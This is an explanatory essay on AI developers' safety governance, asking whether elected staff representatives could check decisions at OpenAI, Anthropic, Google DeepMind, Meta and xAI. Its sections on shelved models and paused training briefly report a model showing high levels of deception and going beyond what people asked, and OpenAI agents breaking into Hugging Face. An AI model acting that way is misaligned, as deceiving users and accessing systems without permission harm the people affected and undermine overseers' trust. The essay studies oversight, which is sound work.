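In a better-designed study of a slightly different question, Harju and colleagues found that Finnish workers' 1991 right to representation in management had no effect on sickness absence, and the estimate was precise. But Finnish workplaces with at least ten employees must also elect a health and safety representative, and by 2009 almost every large workplace had done so. The result therefore suggests that a voice in management adds little to workers' health where safety representatives already exist, but it does not show that safety representatives have no effect.

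### When the people at risk are not the staff

Safety representatives represent the workers who elected them or whose union appointed them. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also requires employers to protect other people, such as customers and neighbours, from the risks of their business, but it gives those people no representatives. The law requires a safety committee to review the measures that protect employees.

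In many industries, the interests of staff and the public overlap because staff are closest to the danger. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, new regulations gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives, whether or not they belonged to a union. Those workers have a personal reason to take gas leaks seriously, because a leak could kill them. The engineers who build an AI model that could help someone design a weapon are usually in no more danger than anyone else, so their elected representative would have to care about strangers' safety without that personal reason.

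There is little evidence on whether staff power protects people outside the workforce, and most of it concerns unions. Some of the best comes from hospitals. *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2016) examines Californian hospitals where nurses voted on whether to unionise. Those where the union won did better than those where it lost on 12 of 13 measures of patients' health that nursing might affect. The paper also found that nurses were more likely to try to unionise where care was getting worse, which is the same selection problem found in the injury studies.

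Nurses can also use their power in ways that hurt patients. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, found that the death rate among patients admitted to New York hospitals during nurses' strikes was about 18% higher than it would otherwise have been. A strike is very different from a committee vote, but the two studies together suggest that the effect on outsiders depends on what kind of power staff have and what they use it for.

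Poor relations between managers and workers can also endanger the public. Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, examined a Firestone tyre factory in Illinois during a bitter dispute in the 1990s. The factory produced more defective tyres around the time managers demanded concessions, and again when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. This supports the idea that giving staff a fair hearing could benefit customers, but Krueger and Mas did not test whether elected representatives would have prevented the dispute.

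The most relevant research on pollution concerns German boards. Scholz and Vitols (2019), in *Board-level codetermination*, found that companies with stronger worker representation were more likely to adopt substantive social and environmental policies, such as specific targets for cutting emissions. They were no more likely to make symbolic gestures, such as joining the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of good corporate behaviour. This is encouraging because worker directors seem to have favoured commitments that outsiders could check. But the finding is a correlation, and a company can set a target and miss it. A more convincing study would compare the emissions of small German corporations formed just before and just after August 1994, though few of them pollute enough for a difference to show.

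## Who decides about safety inside AI developers today?

Some frontier developers have set up bodies to protect the public from dangerous models, but employees elect none of their members. At OpenAI, a committee of a charity's board can stop a release. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI leave safety decisions mostly to managers, and founders control most of the shareholder votes in each corporate group.

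| Developer | Who appoints the overseers | What they can see | What they can stop | Do staff have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from among its own members | Safety processes, and any reports they require from managers | The release of a model | No |
| Anthropic | Trustees choose their successors and elect most of the directors | Directors see board papers; trustees get notice of some major actions | Directors can overrule managers; trustees can only replace directors | On a few protected matters, through special shares; they elect no directors |
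| Google DeepMind | Senior managers | Safety assessments of models and research projects | A release, if the safety evidence is inadequate | No |
| Meta | Senior managers | Risk assessments of models | The development or release of a model | No |
| xAI | Senior managers | Results of safety tests | A release, or a system already running | No |

The last column concerns votes that people have because they work for the company. Many employees also own shares, but not all shares carry votes. Google, for instance, normally pays its staff in a class of Alphabet shares without votes.

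### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity called the OpenAI Foundation still controls it. The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is an American type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The boards of the foundation and the company share members, and Bret Taylor chairs both.

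The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety throughout the company. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to review his own decisions. He left that September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, 2024). The committee now has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

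The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped to secure the committee's powers. They spent a year reviewing OpenAI's plans to reorganise, and OpenAI made commitments to them before the reorganisation took effect in October 2025. These included that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk limits, and that the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding about safety and security. Section 172 of the Companies Act does not normally let British directors set shareholders' interests aside in this way. OpenAI's board would also find it harder than most boards to rewrite the committee's terms, because the two attorneys general would have reason to object.

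Managers still decide first. OpenAI set out the sequence in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and check the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, reviews the results and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk.
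4. The Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document that covers the company's legal obligations, prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI calls the decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold a "holistic judgment". Test results do not determine it automatically, so a lot depends on who makes it. The Safety Advisory Group and various senior managers can propose changes to the framework, and important changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight".

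The committee's weak point is its access to information. Its members are part-time and may first see a release after managers have tested the model, debated it and decided what to do. Worker directors at British Steel had the same problem, although they had no power to stop anything. Even a committee that can stop a release will rarely do so if its members hear only the managers' side.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed someone who should be better than most directors at spotting a weak safety argument. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop a training method in which people's judgments of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, but is only a non-voting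 observer on the company's board. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had become a director of both.)

As Jordan News reported, Christiano has warned that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He advises a US government centre that evaluates frontier models, where he will take no part in any work involving OpenAI, including model evaluations.

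His appointment gives OpenAI much of what an elected staff seat is supposed to provide, including technical skill, some inside knowledge and a willingness to disagree. He is more independent than an employee because Altman cannot pass him over for promotion. But he stopped working at OpenAI in 2021, so he will depend on current staff to learn things about a new model's behaviour that prepared presentations leave out. He also owes his seat to the Foundation's directors, and employees would have no say if the directors replaced him with somebody more agreeable.

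### Anthropic's trust and its directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Unusually, a group of up to five trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the company's directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

Unlike a pension scheme, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no members who can claim a say in who runs it, so the existing trustees choose new ones. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which means its trustees must pursue a purpose instead of serving particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

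The trustees' main power is to elect and remove a majority of the board, which they do through a single special share called Class T. They also advise directors and executives, according to Anthropic. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic ruled out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy in its S-1, the document it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 before selling shares. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could warn the board and replace directors who ignored them, but they could not block the release themselves. Governors of NHS foundation trusts are in much the same position.

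The trustees have a right to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives examples such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

The same account describes how the trust lost its majority on the board. Before the share sale, the trust filled four of the board's seven seats. Ordinary shareholders filled two, held by chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and an investors' representative held the other. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not filled the seat by 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. The chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would normally have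 decided if the two groups had disagreed about a release. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing one director. Elected staff seats would have the same weakness if nobody had to fill a vacancy by a fixed date.

The S-1 also gave the seven co-founders shared control of a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). While all seven remain involved, any four can direct that vote. The founders' vote covers the election of every director the trust does not choose, so the trust and the founders together elect the whole board.

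In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give Anthropic staff special stock with a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. According to Popular AI, the S-1 calls these Class E shares, and their holders vote on certain protections in the company's structure. This is the closest thing to a staff vote at any of the five developers, but it does not let staff choose a director or give anyone a right to read safety papers or question executives.

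It is also unclear whether the vote would make the public safer. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That could be a useful check if the trustees became too timid or too eager for profit, but staff could also help the founders defeat trustees who were trying to slow the company down. AI researchers may dislike outside control as much as Oxford's academics did in 2006.

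According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has at least had to judge whether potentially harmful products were ready for the public, and a good committee can ask experts for help. But the argument that staff would bring knowledge the committee lacks is stronger here than at OpenAI, where Kolter is a professor of machine learning and Christiano has spent years working on alignment.

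The trust has a similar gap. In October 2026, its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the group looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Several outside experts have also questioned how firmly Anthropic's public purpose binds it, telling the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

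### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to such a structure. Google DeepMind is now part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is a listed American company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes in Alphabet.

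Two internal councils review safety at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the company said its Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two senior managers, checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) and recommends ways to reduce them.

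These councils can block a model's general release. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability needs a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risks are acceptably low. The company may not make the model generally available until a governance body accepts that case. The body can be either council or a compliance council that covers all of Google. But managers choose the members, and Google's executives can change a council's membership or its job. A council member who rejects a safety case may be blocking a launch that their own boss wants.

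Google DeepMind has more staff in Britain than most frontier developers, so it is an obvious place to try a British model of staff representation. But a seat on the board of its UK company might achieve little, for the reason Waddington and Conchon gave about multinationals' subsidiaries. An elected member would have more influence on whichever council reviews the safety cases.

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce, and not to release a model that posed a high risk. Senior managers judge how risky a model is. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so neither the directors nor other investors can easily overrule him.

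xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. Its 2025 risk management framework relied on tests of its models and on managers who would each take responsibility for particular risks. It allowed for shutting down a system in an emergency, but it did not create an independent committee with power to do so.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

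Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group would normally have made a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designated would have decided. The Safety and Security Committee would have needed to step in only if managers had wanted to go ahead. A manager publicly explained the decision in terms of the model's behaviour and did not say which body had made it.

The decision is evidence that managers can put safety ahead of a launch. Dropping a model shortly before its release is expensive and embarrassing, and rivals may gain customers while the company prepares a replacement. But the decision does not show whether the committee's members would block a model that Altman wanted to release, or whether they would hear about the objections of staff who disagreed with him. OpenAI's previous board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but could not keep him out, so formal authority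 is an uncertain guide to what a board can do.

Other important decisions come long before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI restarted one of them on 28 August. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company has also introduced an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use.

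A committee that meets only to approve releases would have had no part in any of this. Reviewing releases may be enough if the main danger is criminals misusing a finished product, but an elected member would need to be involved much earlier if a model can do damage while the company is still training or testing it.

### Who delayed Anthropic's training run?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company needed time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said no incident had prompted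 the delay.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The move makes the delay more convincing, because the company gave up some capacity to build better models as well as time.

Amodei introduced the decision with "We recently decided", where "we" could mean the executives, the board or both. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives some indication of who normally decides. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, judged whether safeguards were good enough to train or release a more dangerous model. They then had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, another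 co-founder, so two of the seven people who control the Class F share made the first judgment.

Anthropic had more discretion by November 2026. When it rewrote the policy earlier that year, it dropped a commitment to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. About a month later, Amodei announced that it had slowed down. The leaders deserve credit for the delay, but they were equally free not to order it, and they can decide for themselves when the new standard has been met.

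Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already made this criticism of earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". An elected staff member could help with verification by checking, before training resumed, whether the improvements that justified the delay had been made. They could do little about the competitive pressure against delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

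At both companies, the people in charge chose to stop. Oversight is harder when executives want to continue but well-informed employees think they should not. Such cases are difficult for outsiders to find, because a company has no reason to announce that it overruled its safety staff.

### How staff can report a breach

Employees who think their company has broken its own safety policy can use internal reporting routes. These are separate from the legal protections for whistleblowers, although some new laws also require developers to have an internal route.

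At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline. OpenAI commits to investigating reports and correcting any violation it confirms. Staff may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive details. This right is useful because staff cannot report a violation if they do not know what the tests found. OpenAI also lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. It then follows an internal procedure to determine how serious the incident is and whom to notify.

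Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer could go to one or more board members instead. The company promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and the officer had to give the board regular summaries of confirmed breaches. The exception for complaints about the officer is essential because the officer helps make the decisions most likely to be disputed.

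Alphabet and Meta have general ethics helplines that accept anonymous reports, but these also handle issues such as bribery and harassment. xAI said in its 2025 framework that employees could go to government agencies with concerns about imminent threats to public safety.

An anonymous report suits a frightened employee better than a public argument with an executive, but the company still receives the report, decides whether it has merit and chooses the remedy. British safety representatives from recognised unions have a stronger position because they can investigate a colleague's complaint themselves and report a serious hazard to an official inspector.

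These routes also work best when somebody has clearly broken a rule. An engineer who discovers that colleagues skipped a compulsory test can report the breach. But suppose the model passed every test, and the engineer has seen it mislead users in a way that none of the tests measures. Executives have considered the evidence and judged the remaining risk acceptable, as the policy allows. The engineer disagrees but has no breach to report, and has to hope that someone with a vote will listen.

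## How do staff at frontier developers differ from workers in public bodies?

An elected colleague on the safety committee might listen to that engineer. But staff would first have to elect someone willing to vote against a release, and many of them own shares that could lose value if it is delayed. Nurses who elect a governor and pensioners who nominate a trustee have no such stake.

| | Frontier developer staff | NHS and university staff | Pension scheme members |
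|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Pay, plus shares that can be worth millions | Pay, but no shares | Their own retirement income |
| Another job | Easy for sought-after researchers | Often easy for nurses, harder for many academics | The pension usually stays in the scheme when they change jobs |
| Job protection | Weak in the US, ordinary employment law in the UK | Employment law plus agreed procedures | Annoying the trustees does not cost them their pension |
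| Immigration | Some need an employer to sponsor their visa | Some do too | Irrelevant |
| Criticism | Contracts may forbid it | NHS terms include a right and a duty to raise concerns | Free to criticise |
| Professional code | Voluntary | Binding on doctors and nurses | None, though trustees have legal duties |
| Who suffers if oversight fails | Mostly the public | Mostly patients and students | The members themselves |

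The biggest difference between AI developers and NHS trusts, whose mistakes also mainly hurt outsiders, is money.

### Shares worth millions

A newly qualified nurse in England earns a little over £30,000 a year and gets no extra pay if the hospital cuts corners. According to *Researchers United*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, standout AI researchers were getting pay packages worth $5 million or more a year in early 2025. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes offers of shares that can turn early employees into billionaires.

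OpenAI staff can hold shares worth millions of dollars. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of almost $11 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million, and the others averaged roughly $8 million. The sellers were not typical employees, because they had to have held their shares for at least two years and OpenAI had grown quickly. But long-serving staff are the people colleagues are most likely to know and elect.

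The shares have since become much more valuable. The 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion (RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*). In August 2026 the company bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion (CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). By November, new investment reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the share price rose in line with the valuation, someone who sold $1 million of shares in August missed a gain of about $470,000.

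Anthropic's staff seem to have expected this kind of growth. In February 2026 the company was planning a staff share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Employees then offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). Keeping their shares may have been a good financial decision, but it left them with more to lose from anything that lowered the company's value.

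A stock market listing should make it easier for Anthropic's staff to sell their shares and invest the money elsewhere. Staff at Google DeepMind probably have a weaker conflict of interest, because Alphabet also earns money from advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. A delayed model would affect Alphabet's share price less than that of a company that sells little besides AI models.

### What would a vote for delay cost?

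Take an illustrative employee with $4 million in shares who expects a safety delay to cut their value by 5%. If the employee has the deciding vote and uses it for the delay, the loss is

$$\$4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 = \$200{,}000.$$

The employee would also lose money if an unsafe release caused a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cut the value of the shares by 80%, and let $q$ be the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of one. The delay makes financial sense for the employee only if

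$$0.8q > 0.05,$$

which means that $q$ must be more than 6.25 percentage points. If the delay would cut the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, it would save the employee an average of $64,000 and cost $200,000. For everyone else, a two-point cut in the chance of a disaster would be a bargain. The employee's shares therefore give some reason to avoid disasters, but not nearly enough.

The 5% is an assumption. A short delay might cause no loss, and customers might even value the extra care. But staff may fear much larger losses if they think a rival will use the time to get ahead. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to improve AI.

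Employees risk much less money by voting for a cautious candidate than their elected representative risks by voting for the delay. In an election with 1,000 voters, one vote might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result. Even if the result decided whether the delay happened, voting for a cautious candidate would cost the employee only about $200 on average, so most staff can afford to vote with their consciences. The representative can't, because a casting vote on the committee could cost them the full $200,000. If all 1,000 colleagues have similar holdings, the delay would also cost them $200 million between them, and they might hold that against the representative at the next election.

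People who plan to give their shares to charity still face this conflict, because they still have a reason to want a high price. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of its staff have made similar pledges.

Shares give AI staff nearly the opposite incentive to that of members of a defined benefit pension scheme. A retired member who receives £15,000 a year, for example, has a strong financial reason to want careful trustees, because risky investments mostly benefit the employer if they succeed but can cost the member part of the pension if they fail. The Pension Protection Fund, a public body that compensates members of failed schemes, limits that loss. AI staff with shares profit from a gamble that succeeds, while outsiders bear much of the loss if it fails.

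### Leaving, being dismissed and staying in the country

A representative who fears unemployment is unlikely to challenge the chief executive. Leading AI researchers have less reason for this fear than most workers because rivals compete to hire them. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article about the union campaign in DeepMind's London office, the company is so worried about losing staff that it has not had layoffs in years.

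Some of DeepMind's British staff have had contracts that stopped them working for a rival for up to a year after leaving, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). The company kept paying their salaries during the ban, and its length depended partly on how important the person was (heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*). Google defended the clauses as standard. A year's paid leave causes little hardship, but it is a long time to be away from a field that changes every month, and the most knowledgeable people are likely to face the longest bans. California, where most of their American counterparts work, does not enforce such bans.

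People who receive shares in stages over several years can lose a lot of money if they are dismissed, because those who leave early normally lose the shares they have not yet received. American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. In Britain, most employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years in a job, a period that will fall to six months in January 2027. NHS staff have the same legal rights, as well as disciplinary procedures agreed with unions, and they do not lose shares if they are dismissed.

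It can be hard to tell a dismissal from a resignation. An AI engineer handed out leaflets at DeepMind's London offices against Google's work for the Israeli government. He claims that Google unfairly dismissed him, while the company concluded after meetings with him that he had resigned (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*). DeepMind disputes his account.

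Staff who need a visa have more to fear from losing their jobs. A British Skilled Worker visa depends on an employer's sponsorship, and someone who loses the job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Holders of the American H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days as well. A well-known researcher will probably find a sponsor quickly, and some have visas that do not depend on an employer, but a junior engineer with children at a local school may decide to keep quiet. The NHS also relies heavily on staff from abroad, so this problem is not specific to AI companies.

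### Who has a professional duty to speak up?

Nurses' professional code requires them to raise concerns about patient safety without delay, and their regulator can strike them off for a serious breach. Doctors have a similar duty. Pension trustees must report significant breaches of the law to The Pensions Regulator. A nurse whose manager asks them to keep quiet can answer that doing so might end their career.

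AI engineers do not need a licence to work. Professional societies for computing publish codes that put the public interest first, but engineers can have long careers without joining a society, and those who are expelled can keep working. A staff representative elected at an AI developer would therefore have to rely more on personal conviction than a registered nurse does.

The codes do not guarantee that staff will speak up. They applied at Mid Staffordshire, where many staff stayed silent about terrible care. They probably work best for people who already want to speak up and need a reason their manager will find hard to dismiss.

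### Contracts that forbid criticism

Almost every company makes its staff keep secrets. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. In autumn 2026 it emerged that some of DeepMind's British staff had signed clauses that lasted for life.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had been using AI to make the electricity grid more efficient. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she urged colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss the project at a meeting. Liguori said news links she shared internally disappeared if they contained the word "genocide".

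She resigned on 20 October 2026 and criticised Google publicly despite the clause. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for dismissal, but that "being sued by Google is different". Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and some made comparisons with George Orwell's *1984*. One told the Washington Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

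Google responded in stages. It had recently removed the ban on criticism by former employees from new staff's contracts. In early November an executive told existing British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Staff wanted Google to change the old contracts too, and by 1 December it was considering this, Steinhorn reported.

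The promise is worth having, because breaking it would embarrass the company. But a future executive could take a different view, so a former employee who spoke out would still be risking their savings. The changes also mainly help people who have left. This may not matter much for a serving representative, since any committee member would have to keep its discussions confidential. The greater problem is in the election, because colleagues can't choose well between candidates if managers delete what the candidates write.

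Steinhorn reports that Liguori looked into other frontier developers' contracts and found none with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI's earlier terms were arguably harsher. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and could not admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions. OpenAI dropped the terms after Piper's report, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

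Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, had refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much, but his refusal shows that not everyone who owns shares will put them first. By contrast, the NHS's national terms of employment give staff a right and a duty to raise concerns about patient safety.

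### OpenAI's staff letter

Over five days in November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees of an AI developer can have. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors who owned no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

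The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave staff no examples. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chair, and he left the company the same day. Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI team.

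On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. The letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

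Many OpenAI staff had been about to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The deal valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead early in 2024, after he returned.

Cynics concluded that staff had signed to protect their money. The timing and the size of the sums fit that explanation. But OpenAI's workforce had roughly doubled that year, so hundreds of signatories were recent recruits who probably had few shares ready to sell. They could still expect shares later, which a walkout to Microsoft might have made worthless unless Microsoft replaced them.

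The staff's own explanation was that the board had acted incompetently and endangered the company's work. They accused the directors of telling managers that letting the company collapse could be "consistent with the mission". Many employees admired Altman, and almost anyone would have been alarmed if a successful company lost its chief executive without a proper explanation. If the board wanted the staff's support, it should have given its reasons.

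Toner gave a less flattering account in 2024. She said staff had heard that the only options were Altman's return with a new board or the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against people. Because the letter was public and anyone could see who had not signed, a secret ballot would have been a better guide to what staff wanted.

All these motives would have led people to sign, so we can't tell from a total above 90% which mattered most. Most signatories probably had more than one. However, staff were clearly not voting on a safety measure.

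An outside law firm reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

The letter shows that AI staff can force out overseers who have no financial stake in the company, and do it within days, but it does not show that they would vote down a safety delay. Brookings' commentary suggests that a board's discussion about firing a chief executive might go differently if staff had a representative on it. In 2023 such a representative could have warned the directors how colleagues would react and pressed them to explain themselves, but might also have told Altman that they planned to fire him.

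### Why staff might still be a good check

Staff with conflicts of interest can still improve a committee, as long as they are better placed than the people who would otherwise decide. Brockman said in court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $30 billion, according to The Decoder, so a 5% fall would cost him about $1.5 billion. An engineer with $4 million in shares has far less at stake in dollars, though the shares may be a larger part of the engineer's wealth.

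Brookings' commentary makes the fullest case for relying on AI staff. It argues that they are closest to the technology, so they may see a flaw before executives do and know which remedies would work. They also have less pride invested in past decisions and are very hard to replace. The commentary reports one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. A company can ignore one such person, but it would struggle if many left at once.

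The commentary also claims that staff have less incentive than leaders to maximise the value of the company's shares. That is harder to believe of long-serving employees after the share sales of 2025 and 2026. The commentary concedes that a single employee probably could not stop the release of a risky model, which is a good argument for giving staff a formal role.

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the dangers seriously. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 10% or more. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, although the invitations offered payment and revealed little about the subject,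 which should have reduced this bias. Most of the people surveyed did not work at frontier developers.

A smaller survey from 2023 is more relevant because it included staff at leading AI developers. Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from these companies, universities and civil society to judge a list of safety practices, and 51 (55%) replied. Of those, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. Respondents from the developers agreed with the proposed practices more, on average, than those from universities or civil society. But the researchers had picked people who knew about safety and governance. Sales staff or engineers rushing to finish a product, who would also have votes, might answer differently.

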